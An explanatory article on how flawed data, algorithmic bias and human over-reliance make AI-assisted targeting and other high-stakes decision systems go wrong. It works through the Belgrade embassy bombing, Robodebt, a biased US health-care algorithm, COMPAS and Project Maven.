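# Flawed data, biased algorithms and over-reliance: how AI-assisted targeting and other high-stakes decisions go wrong

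## How does an AI recommendation become a decision, and where can it go wrong?

A decision-support system is software that ranks, classifies or recommends while a person formally decides. Welfare agencies use such systems to pick out possibly fraudulent claims, hospitals to mark scans that may show disease, police forces to choose where to patrol, and armies to propose targets. The US military, for example, uses the Maven Smart System to combine intelligence feeds and manage targets. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, divide the work of such systems into describing (filtering and flagging information), predicting (for example, where enemy troops may move) and recommending (nominating a target or proposing a course of action). A system may do one or all of these, using hand-written rules or a model trained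 on large amounts of data.

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system does not attack targets itself, so a wrong output causes harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it. How much protection that human step gives has been a pressing question since February 28, 2026, when at least two strikes hit a school in session in the Iranian city of Minab, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).

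### One building, from photograph to strike

In a hypothetical case, an army is watching a town across a border. One morning, a satellite photographs a two-storey building at the edge of the town, with two trucks in the yard and a tall aerial on the roof. The information is already incomplete, because the photograph shows roofs and vehicles at one moment but not who works inside.

An analyst then records the building's coordinates, the date and a category, "communications post". Most people who deal with the building after that will see only her entry, not the photograph. Data error can arise in this record, which may be out of date, mislabelled, incomplete, attached to the wrong person or place, or unsupported by any measurement. If the aerial had belonged to a taxi firm all along, the category would have been unsupported by the evidence from the first day. In this case the analyst was right,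 but her entry became out of date two years later, when the soldiers left, a dental clinic took over the lease and nobody amended the record.

Next, a model scores how closely the building resembles others that analysts have labelled as military, using the stored category, newer satellite images and a count of mobile phones in the area. The clinic has a yard full of vehicles and a waiting room full of phones, and it scores 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. Resemblance is a proxy, a measurable substitute for what one wants to know, whether soldiers use the building today.

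This stage can introduce algorithmic bias, which is systematic error in a model's outputs that falls more heavily on some groups, places or kinds of case. If nearly all the civilian examples in the training data came from city centres, the model may give high scores to busy premises at the edge of any town, even if every record is correct.

A threshold turns the score into a recommendation. The building goes on the list because someone set the threshold at 0.80; at 0.85 it would have stayed off. Choosing the threshold is a policy decision as much as an engineering one, because a lower threshold flags more real military posts but also more civilian buildings, such as dental clinics. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account of a strike that the casualty-monitoring group Airwars wrote to explain the technology, describes software that scores residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they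 are to belong to the opposing army. The software classifies everyone who scores seven or above as a member, including the man at the centre of the story, who scores exactly seven.

The officer on duty then sees a red marker on a screen, the words "communications post" and the figure 83 per cent. The date of the original photograph is two clicks away. The figure is a resemblance score, and perhaps nobody has ever checked such scores against what turned out to be true, but he could easily read it as an 83 per cent chance that the building is military. Blanchard and Bruun point out that these systems are meant to simplify the picture by filtering out complexity and noise. A misleading display can therefore result from a design choice, even when nothing has malfunctioned.

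The officer approves the recommendation, and an aircrew acts on it. Over-reliance is most visible at the approval step. It means trusting a system more than its accuracy warrants, or expecting it to make checks it wasn't designed to make. The officer may accept the label without question because earlier labels proved correct. He may also assume the software has checked the address against a register of medical premises, when nobody built that check.

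If the damage report after the strike reads "communications post destroyed", the false label goes back into the database, apparently confirmed, and engineers may train the next version of the model on it.

Over-reliance can also begin much earlier. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* places it mainly when clinicians use a finished model, but potentially also at annotation, when people label images with an algorithm's help. In targeting, an analyst who accepts whatever category the software suggests for a new photograph is over-relying on it before there is any target to approve.

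A benefit-fraud check goes through the same stages. An employer reports a claimant's earnings, and the agency stores them under a name. A model scores the claim for risk, and if the score passes a cut-off, the system flags the claim for investigation. A caseworker sees the flag on screen and confirms it, and the agency stops the payments or demands money back.

### Kinds of error

Random errors, such as a mistyped digit or a cloud hiding a yard, have no common direction, so a second, independent measurement will usually expose them. Systematic errors repeat in the same direction. If the army's mapping software shifts every coordinate a hundred metres east, a second reading from the same map will agree with the first, and averaging ten thousand readings will give a more precise position that is still a hundred metres off.

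Algorithmic bias is systematic by definition, while data errors can be random or systematic. A mistyped digit is a random error, but if nobody rechecks old entries, the whole database will tend to describe buildings as they used to be. The distinction matters a great deal to anyone trying to repair the system, but less to the people in a targeted building, because either kind of error can kill them.

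The remaining terms are easier to follow with numbers. Suppose the army uses 50 of the town's 1,000 buildings. The software flags 40 buildings, and the army actually uses 30 of them.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | A flagged case that does not belong to the category sought | The dental clinic appears on the target list, one of 10 such mistakes |
| False negative | A case that belongs to the category but that the system passes over | A command post in a cellar scores 0.40 and stays off the list, one of 20 such misses |
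| Base rate | The share of the whole population that truly belongs to the category | 50 buildings in 1,000, or 5 per cent |
| Precision, or positive predictive value | The share of flagged cases that truly belong to the category | 30 buildings in 40, or 75 per cent |
| Commission error | A person follows a wrong recommendation | The officer approves the strike on the clinic |
| Omission error | A person misses a problem because the system raised no alert | No warning about patients appears, so nobody looks for any |
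| Algorithm aversion | A person rejects a system's advice when following it would have been right | The software correctly marks a building as a school and the officer overrules it |

A false positive is an error in the system's output, and it leads to a commission error only if someone acts on it. If the officer asks for a fresh image, sees the clinic's sign and removes the building from the list, the system has still produced a false positive, but he has not made a commission error.

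False negatives also cause harm. Soldiers may die if the software misses an enemy post, and a missed fraudulent claim costs public money. For any model, moving the threshold to reduce one kind of mistake generally increases the other.

Algorithm aversion and over-trust in software are not two ends of a single scale. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, argue that a strong tendency to over-trust rules out aversion, but that a person without that tendency may simply use the system as intended. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists several reasons people under-use good advice: an inflated view of their own abilities, distrust after past errors, and pre-existing discomfort with automation.

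### Automation bias and over-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to let a system's output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. A widely used definition, from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, covers both omission and commission errors. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, quotes their description of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a heuristic being a mental shortcut. In the invented case, the officer shows automation bias if they would have ordered a new photograph on a colleague's hunch about the building, but don't order one now because the screen already shows an answer.

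Over-reliance is a practice, so an organisation can over-rely on AI even if nobody in it has much automation bias. Suppose headquarters cuts the team that re-examines targets from twenty analysts to four because the software produces lists so quickly. The four may distrust every label they see, but they will still approve most of them because they only have time to check one in ten properly.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust guides a person's intention to rely on a system, but the wish to save time or reduce workload also affects what the person then does. Written procedures can have the same effect. Kahn and colleagues attribute operators' passivity mostly to human error, though critics often blame the software. They make an exception for procedures that require staff to carry out recommendations without critical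 thought, which an officer may follow exactly without being biased.

Many authors, including Kahn and colleagues, define automation bias as a tendency to over-rely, but it is still useful to distinguish automation bias from over-reliance because the remedies differ. A course that teaches officers to question the system's output may weaken automation bias, but it won't help four analysts who have to do the work of twenty people.

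### Why "a human decides" does not show that a human checked

The law of war makes people responsible for the decision to attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued in a 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General that humans must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide on or carry out are lawful, and that they remain accountable for those determinations. It does not object to decision-support systems as such, and thinks they may help reduce civilian harm if they are well designed and properly used.

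An approval shows only that someone with authority accepted a recommendation. To check the recommendation, that person needs evidence from another source, the time and skill to understand that evidence, and the freedom to say no.

In a fictional scenario from Airwars, an analyst cannot read the dialect of an intercepted message and the duty translator is unavailable, so she has to trust the machine translation. She then has three minutes to review the evidence behind a man's score. She looks at some of it, skips the rest and confirms the score, and her commanders quickly sign off on the next step. Several people have now made decisions, but no one has verified the translation that the alarm was based on.

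Blanchard and Bruun describe the person in this position as a "passive approver". They argue that speed makes the problem worse, because attacks can follow one another before better information about a target arrives. At the extreme, an army effectively uses a decision-support system as an autonomous weapon, with only nominal oversight from its operator. Whether this happens depends heavily on what they call control architectures, the arrangements that determine who may authorise what, under which conditions and with how much automation. One headquarters could verify each output while another, using the same software, approves them all without checking. An outsider who sees a signature in both cases cannot tell whether anyone checked, which is why *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026), summarising earlier research, warns of a misleading appearance of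 robust human oversight.

Adding more approvals may not help. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual of US targeting doctrine from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, already sets out a process with many steps. Someone nominates a site as a potential target, and staff open an electronic folder for the intelligence, planning and legal information about it. Once the folder meets set standards, the site moves to a list of candidates. A board validates it, and a commander approves a prioritised list. Specialists match weapons to the target and estimate the collateral damage, and others assess the result after the strike.

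In one step of this chain, vetting, intelligence agencies help establish a site's actual function. The doctrine makes vetting optional and advises against requiring it for every target, because that would overstretch the agencies. It is meant for targets that the commander considers at high risk of mischaracterisation or of dual use, and the agencies' answers do not restrict the commander's authority to attack.

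Validation is a separate check of whether the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. If the dental clinic goes through this chain without vetting, a lawyer reads "communications post" in the folder and concludes, correctly, that an enemy communications post is a lawful target. A weapons specialist estimates the harm to civilians around the building but, relying on the same entry, counts none inside. Both conclusions would be sound if the entry were true. This is a shared-source error, which several checks miss because they all rely on the same record or assumption.

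US doctrine does provide a separate safeguard, a no-strike list of protected sites such as hospitals and schools, which staff are to update continuously. But this list can also be out of date, so it protects the clinic only if someone has noticed that the soldiers left and has added the clinic to the list.

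## How does bad data produce a wrong recommendation?

A US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on May 7, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. The list of protected sites that should have prevented the strike was out of date. The planners used maps, databases and review meetings, but no AI. US officials later explained publicly and in unusual detail what had gone wrong, and most of those problems would mislead a modern decision-support system in the same way.

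### The Belgrade embassy

The planners meant to hit the headquarters of the Yugoslav Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which supported the Yugoslav military. In *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), CIA director George Tenet told a House committee that his officers had the street address but needed coordinates. They consulted two commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and a US government map from 1997. None of them showed the headquarters or the site the Chinese embassy had moved to in 1996.

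One officer then estimated the position with intersection and resection, land-navigation techniques for locating distant points. They give only an approximate location, and Tenet said nobody should use them for aerial targeting. The officer picked the embassy, which was about 300 metres from the real headquarters.

A second check should have caught the mistake. Staff ran the coordinates through several databases to see whether any embassy, hospital, school or place of worship stood nearby. Every database that listed the Chinese embassy still placed it at its old site, about four miles away, so the search found nothing. The specialists who estimated collateral damage used the same incomplete data and also found nothing. Satellite images did not reveal the mistake either, because the building had no visible flags, seals or markings.

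Reviewers at the US military's European Command and the Joint Staff also checked the target. Their database check compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those an analyst had already entered for the same target, so the two were bound to match. Tenet called the process circular. At three CIA meetings to review the nomination, nobody asked how the officer had found the building. Deputy Secretary of Defense John Hamre testified in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* that senior officers would have questioned the location if the target folder had stated how it was found. The folder didn't say, and the approvers assumed, as they normally did, that the location was right.

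Hamre also said that this was the only misidentification of its kind among more than 900 targets. That count was provisional, because in 14 of the 30 incidents of unintended damage he listed, the Pentagon did not yet know whether a person or a machine was at fault. The process was also unusual. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999) reports that the CIA picked no other target in the whole campaign, and that Tenet admitted the agency had no written procedure for the officers who picked this one. The case is therefore much better evidence of how one error can get past several reviews than of how often such errors happen.

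### Stale records

A simple calculation gives a sense of how quickly a database goes out of date if nobody rechecks it. Suppose that 1 per cent of the sites in a database change use each year. The 1 per cent is assumed, not measured. If changes happen at a steady rate, the share of sites still in their original use after *t* years is e^(−0.01*t*), where e is the mathematical constant of about 2.718. After seven years the share that has changed is

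1 − e^(−0.07) ≈ 0.068, or about 6.8 per cent.

In a database of 1,000 sites, about 68 entries would then be wrong. At half the assumed rate, 3.4 per cent of entries would be wrong, and at three times the rate, almost 19 per cent. War could easily raise the rate, because soldiers leave barracks they expect the enemy to bomb and displaced families move into whatever buildings are empty.

A stale entry can endanger civilians, as in the case of the dental clinic, or hide a real target, such as a former warehouse that soldiers have moved into.

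Regular checks reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. If staff re-examined a seventh of the sites each year, so that entries ranged in age from new to seven years old, about 3.4 per cent would be wrong at any time. The Belgrade embassy's entry was only about three years out of date. By the same formula, 3 per cent of entries of that age would be wrong.

Agencies may also neglect the entries that protect civilians. Tenet told the committee that the databases existed "to catalog targets not non-targets", so diplomatic buildings got relatively little attention. He added that managers often cut database maintenance first when money was short, and that staff widely saw the work as unrewarding.

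### Corrections that never reach the system

Sometimes an organisation has the right information but its decision system uses the wrong information. In 1997 a US intelligence report gave the Chinese embassy's new address, but the report was mainly about something else, and nobody copied the address into the database. US officials had visited the embassy several times since the move, and some CIA employees knew where it was, but nobody consulted them about the target.

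One officer, who had heard of the nomination by chance, doubted that the chosen building was the headquarters because he remembered seeing, years before, that the headquarters stood a block away. Three days before the strike, he telephoned the task force in Naples to say so. That evening he found supporting information, but he left for training without managing to pass it on. When he returned on May 7, he learned that the building was on that night's list. He called Naples again and heard that the aircraft was already on its way. The people on that call later remembered it differently. The officers in Europe understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target.

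One way software makes this kind of failure more likely is that a model reads only the fields its designers connected to it, such as a site's category, coordinates and date. A comment in a free-text box, an email or another agency's file doesn't affect the score, however clear it is to a human reader. A planner who feels uneasy can at least call a colleague. The comparable question in the Minab case is what happened to an analyst's 2019 note about a site in the US target database.

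Even a correction made in the right database can reach the model too late. If headquarters copies the database on the first of each month and the model uses that copy, an entry corrected on the second stays wrong in the copy for about four weeks.

### Wrong labels and mistaken identity

A wrong label, such as "communications post" for a taxi firm with an aerial, misdescribes that building. If engineers also use the entry as a training example, it can make the model misclassify other buildings.

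The second effect matters more when the wrong labels are systematic than when they are random. If analysts mislabel one building in twenty at random, a model with thousands of examples can still learn roughly what a military post looks like. If they mislabel every taxi firm with an aerial, the model learns that a yard full of cars and an aerial mean a military post, and it will apply that rule in towns no analyst has studied. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly argues that a targeting model would probably show the biases of the people who created, trained and tested it.

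In a case of mistaken identity, the description may be accurate but belong to another person or thing. The procurement headquarters in Belgrade was a military target, but the officer attached its description to the wrong building.

When a system identifies a person, the weak point is often the link between a device and its user. In the fictional strike that Airwars describes, a phone enters a building under surveillance, and the software uses telecoms registration data to match it to a 30-year-old man called Christo. The registration only shows who signed up for the SIM card, and a brother, a colleague or someone who bought the phone second-hand might have had it that day. Once the system has made the match, it treats all its data on Christo, including his contacts, social media posts and movements past cameras, as evidence about the person in the building. Because that data is true of Christo,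 it can make a false match look stronger.

### Missing negative examples

A model needs examples of both military and civilian buildings to learn the difference between them. The most useful civilian examples are buildings that looked military until an analyst examined them and decided otherwise.

Suppose analysts examine 200 buildings that have both an aerial and trucks in the yard. They conclude that 120 are military and 80 are not, and the army keeps only the 120 files. Every building with an aerial and trucks in the remaining records is military, so a model trained on those records cannot learn that 40 per cent of the original buildings with these features were not. Engineers could add ordinary houses as negative examples, but houses are easy to tell apart from military posts, so adding them would do little to improve the model's performance on the hard cases.

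Israel's military appears to have had this problem in 2021. *Gaza Conflict 2021 Assessment* (2021), an after-action report on that May's fighting that the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA) commissioned from retired senior US officers, describes how Israel used machine learning to find patterns typical of Hamas command posts and rocket launchers. Analysts reviewed the potential targets. According to the report, the military lacked data to train its algorithms "on what is not a target", because it had not kept records of the intelligence that analysts had examined and rejected.

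Later accounts apply this finding to the Gospel, the Israeli system that recommends buildings and other targets to an analyst. The original passage refers only to "this system", so the link is an inference, though a plausible one because Israel used the Gospel in the same conflict. The report also describes the situation in 2021, so it cannot show how Israel trained later versions.

The flaw is probably real, because the officers who wrote the report had no obvious reason to invent a detail unflattering to Israel. They travelled there, spoke to senior officials and concluded that Israel had complied with the law of war. Jewish Insider's *JINSA report defends Israel's conduct in Gaza but critiques its larger strategy* (2024), which covers a later JINSA study, calls the institute a "reliably pro-Israel think tank". However, the officers' account of the flaw seems to rest on what Israeli officials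 told them.

The same gap makes some of the report's praise harder to assess. JINSA judged the target folders of 2021 to be much more accurate than those of 2014. It also describes a "virtuous cycle" in which the algorithms learned from existing data to detect similar patterns in new intelligence, and so found more targets. Without the rejected cases, nobody could use the archive to calculate how often analysts rejected buildings that the software had flagged. A model that learns only from accepted targets can get faster at finding similar ones, whether or not the earlier decisions were correct.

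### Figures inferred rather than observed

Australia's Robodebt scheme produced false debts from records that could be entirely correct. It used people's annual income to infer their income in single fortnights, which nobody had observed.

The Department of Human Services began the scheme in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits, going back to the 2010–11 financial year. A claimant's entitlement for each fortnight depended on their income in that fortnight. The department compared the income people had reported with tax office data, and where it had only a total for a longer period, it divided that total evenly across the fortnights. Officials called this income averaging, and it was a fixed rule that didn't use a trained model.

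For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, A$26,000 in all, then lose her job and claim benefit for the other 13. She truthfully reports earning nothing while claiming. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights of the year, at A$1,000 each.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 each | Nothing | A$26,000 |
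| What averaging assigns her | A$1,000 each | A$1,000 each | A$26,000 |
| Apparent undeclared income | None, as she made no claim | A$1,000 each | A$13,000 |

The average understates her income while she is working and overstates it while she isn't. The two errors cancel out over the year, but she claimed benefit only in the fortnights when her income was overstated, so the error always counts against her. Assuming the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar of income, the department would demand A$6,500 that she didn't owe.

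An auditor who checked the averaged figures against the tax record would find that they matched exactly, since 26 times A$1,000 is A$26,000. But the check would be circular, like the one in Belgrade, because the averages came from that same record.

Many people's earnings varied over the year. *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, in The Conversation, quotes a former student who had worked full-time for the first six months of a year, then stopped to study and claimed a student benefit. The department averaged the earnings over the whole year. The article also cites official 2014 statistics showing that around 53 per cent of casual workers had pay that varied from one pay period to the next. The social policy scholar Peter Whiteford told ANU Reporter, in *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, that he had warned about the method in 2017 and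 had thought at the time that the department could not possibly have used it.

An apparent overpayment quickly became a demand for money. Self-Employed Australia, which reproduces part of the official inquiry's report, says the department took deductions from people still on benefit and required everyone else to agree to repayments. If they did not respond, the department could bring in debt collectors and could also take their tax refunds.

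The Robodebt scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by Catherine Holmes, found that the department's use of income averaging neither produced accurate results nor complied with the law. In her preface, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes calls income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". Her report also calls the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. According to The New Daily (2023), the inquiry heard evidence that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about the scheme's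 legality.

Counts of the people affected by Robodebt range from under 400,000 to more than 500,000, partly because they measure different things. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily counts only the money the government collected, which was more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

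On June 23, 2026, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. This adds to about A$112 million distributed in 2022 and the debts that the government refunded or cancelled, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The scheme's administrator expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, while people who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, by Garbutt-Young, puts the number of registered claimants at about 125,000, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each. The judge gave particular thanks to two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after receiving robodebt notices.

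### Why a better model does not help

A model can distinguish two cases only if something in its inputs differs between them. If the database describes an army post and a dental clinic in the same words, and the satellite images look alike, even a perfect model must give both the same score. A more powerful model would not have identified the Chinese embassy from a database that placed it four miles away and a photograph that showed no flag. A faster computer would not have fixed Robodebt either, because it would still have divided an annual income of A$26,000 evenly across 26 fortnights.

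More capable models can even make things worse. When labels are consistently wrong, a model that fits its training data more closely also reproduces the errors more closely. A better model does help if it can use new evidence that a weaker one could not interpret, such as a recent image of patients queuing at the door, though much of the improvement then comes from the image.

Testing may not reveal any of this, because engineers usually need a list of correct answers to score a model against, and the obvious list is the database itself. If the database is out of date, an army that relies on the test scores can choose the less accurate of two models. In the staleness calculation, 68 of 1,000 sites had changed use. A model that simply repeats the database category for every site would score 100 per cent, although its true accuracy is 93.2 per cent. A second model that works from new images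 and classifies every site correctly would score only 93.2 per cent, because its 68 corrections would be counted as mistakes.

A reported accuracy figure therefore means little unless we know where the correct answers came from, including the 90 per cent reported for Lavender, an Israeli database of suspected militants. Both official inquiries asked for this kind of information. Hamre suggested that target folders describe how the analyst had located the target. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that agencies document the assumptions behind such compliance measures and the sources of their data, and that governments open the rules of automated systems to independent experts.

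A sound test checks the database's entries against information from outside it. If staff visited 100 randomly chosen sites out of the 1,000, they could expect to find about seven wrong entries, and the chance of finding none would be less than one in a thousand. New photographs alone might not reveal an error, because a building may be unmarked, as the embassy in Belgrade was. But any of the US officials who had visited the embassy since 1996 could have corrected its address.

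## How can an algorithm be biased even when its records are correct?

An algorithm can err systematically even if every entry in its database is correct. Its designers may have trained it to predict the wrong quantity. It may wrongly flag members of one group more often than another because what it looks for is more common in that group. Or an organisation may use it in a place or season unlike the one its training examples came from. The best evidence comes from American hospitals and courts, where researchers obtained both the algorithms' scores and a record of what happened afterwards. There is much less public evidence about targeting.

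### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to decide who needs one most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019) studies a widely used product of this kind. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the paper for data-science students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. According to SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, the software reaches 70 million patients a year.

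The software scored each patient using the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs. It did not use race. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. If they scored above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their doctors to consider the programme for them.

The researchers had the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They also had the software's inputs, the quantity it was trained to predict, and the patients' later medical records, all of which outsiders rarely get for commercial software. They could therefore compare the health of Black and white patients with the same score, and they found that the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients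 had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe illness among Black patients with the same scores.

This happened because the software predicted how much a patient would cost in the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Cost measures the care people receive, and patients who have no transport, cannot leave work or distrust doctors may receive less care than they need. Even if every bill were correct and the model predicted costs perfectly, it would still underestimate how ill Black patients were.

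Black patients in the sample cost more on average than white patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were sicker. The shortfall in spending on them appeared only when the researchers compared equally sick people.

To estimate the effect on the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This widely quoted result relies on data about patients' actual health, which no software has in advance.

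A second experiment gives a better idea of what a real product could achieve. The researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the quantity each one predicted. The table shows the results for the patients each model ranked in the top 3 per cent.

| Quantity predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
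| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, but that group then accounted for less of the spending. Which model is better depends on what the programme is for. The manufacturer's choice to predict cost was understandable, since hospitals run these programmes partly to save money and much of the industry did the same.

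The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy for illness. A condition is counted only after a doctor diagnoses it, and Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits. The count may therefore understate how ill they were.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own national data on 3,695,943 insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores, so the problem was not limited to one hospital. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried predicting a mixture of health and cost instead, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

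Doctors did little to correct the scores, although they received extra information about patients and could recommend them for the programme. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have produced 18.3 per cent, which was not a statistically significant difference in the paper's test. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have produced 26.9 per cent.

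Leaving out race did not prevent the bias, and it often won't in other cases. Loftus, Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2018) point out in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that an address can reveal a person's race fairly accurately and that vocabulary can reveal a good deal about their upbringing. A targeting model without a field for ethnicity could get much the same information from a person's district and dialect.

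### Equal precision, unequal errors

COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared its scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their later records. Among defendants who were not charged with a new crime within two years, the program had rated about 45 per cent of Black defendants and about 23 per cent of white defendants as medium or high risk. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black people.

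Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given rating meant much the same thing for Black and white defendants. Among those rated medium or high risk in ProPublica's data, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants reoffended. Both sides had correct figures but were measuring different things.

ProPublica looked at the false-positive rate, which is the share of people outside the category whom the system wrongly flags. Northpointe looked at precision, or how many of the flags were right. One equation connects the two:

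FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)

FPR is the false-positive rate, p the base rate, PPV the precision, and FNR the miss rate, which is the share of true cases the system misses. The equation follows from counting flags in a group of N people. The system correctly flags N × p × (1−FNR) people. Multiplying that by (1−PPV)/PPV gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing the result by the N × (1−p) people outside the category gives the false-positive rate.

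Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and the system has a precision of 0.7 and a miss rate of 0.3 in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 90/700 = 12.9% |

Seven in ten flags are correct in both groups, so a judge who sees only the flags has no reason to treat the groups differently. But a person who would never reoffend is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged in group A as in group B.

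To even out the false-positive rates by bringing group A's down to 12.9 per cent at the same precision, the system would have to miss 70 per cent of group A's reoffenders instead of 30 per cent. If it kept the miss rate at 30 per cent, its precision in group A would have to rise to about 84 per cent. A flag would then indicate a different likelihood of reoffending in each group, and engineers may not be able to build a model that good.

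The Broward County figures fit the equation. About 51 per cent of the Black defendants and 39 per cent of the white defendants reoffended by ProPublica's measure, and the miss rates were 28 and 48 per cent. Putting these rounded figures into the equation gives false-positive rates of 44 and 23 per cent. Loftus and colleagues credit two groups of researchers with showing that the two standards conflict. A system cannot have the same precision, false-positive rate and miss rate in both groups unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

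The mathematics cannot determine which standard a court should use. The base rates used in it also came from police and court records, and may not match actual rates of offending. Obermeyer and colleagues note that models of this type predict measured crime, which partly depends on how closely police watch each group. If police catch a larger share of Black offenders than of other offenders, the recorded base rates exaggerate any real difference between the groups.

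In targeting, a commander would care about how reliable the list of suspected fighters is, while a civilian would care about the chance of being wrongly flagged. Suppose fighters make up 10 per cent of the adults in one district and 2 per cent in another, and the software again has a precision of 0.7 and a miss rate of 0.3 in both. The commander gets equally reliable lists, but the software wrongly flags about 3.3 per cent of civilians in the first district and 0.6 per cent in the second. Civilians who live among many fighters therefore run more than five times the risk of being wrongly flagged.

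Unequal errors can also have causes other than differences in base rates. Face recognition software compares two photographs, and a false positive is a match between photographs of two different people. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of 189 algorithms on more than 18 million photographs. False-positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. With high-quality application photographs, they were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest for Eastern Europeans. The rate at which the software failed to match two photographs of the same person varied much less, usually by a factor of less than three.

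The likely cause is the range of faces in the training data, since several algorithms from Chinese developers did not have high false-positive rates for East Asian faces. Police in the United States have wrongly arrested people after false matches. NIST still tests newer algorithms and publishes results by group. Products differ widely, so its 2019 ranges do not describe any particular system on sale today.

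### When conditions change

Image-recognition models can fail in a similar way when the scenery changes. A model learns which patterns of pixels go with the label "tank". If nearly all its examples show tanks on sand, those patterns may include a dark outline against pale ground and a hard-edged shadow. Snow on the hull changes both, so the model may miss the tank even if every label in the training data is correct and the new photograph is sharp.

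An average score can hide a model's poor performance on some kinds of image. Suppose a test set contains 900 desert images, of which the model gets 90 per cent right, and 100 snow images, of which it gets 40 per cent right. Its overall score is 85 per cent, but an army that fights in snow will get 40 per cent accuracy.

According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of reporting by Bloomberg, the military targeting system Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time in tests. Human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps were correct 84 per cent of the time. Maven's training data emphasised deserts, and its success rate fell in other environments.

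The original source is a February 2024 feature by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces its opening, which describes a 2020 exercise in which the software picked out a decommissioned tank on satellite images and soldiers confirmed the choice. The 60 per cent figure is therefore more than two and a half years old and may well understate what the software can do now. The summary also leaves out the number of false alarms, so we cannot work out from the figure how often the software correctly identified the objects it highlighted.

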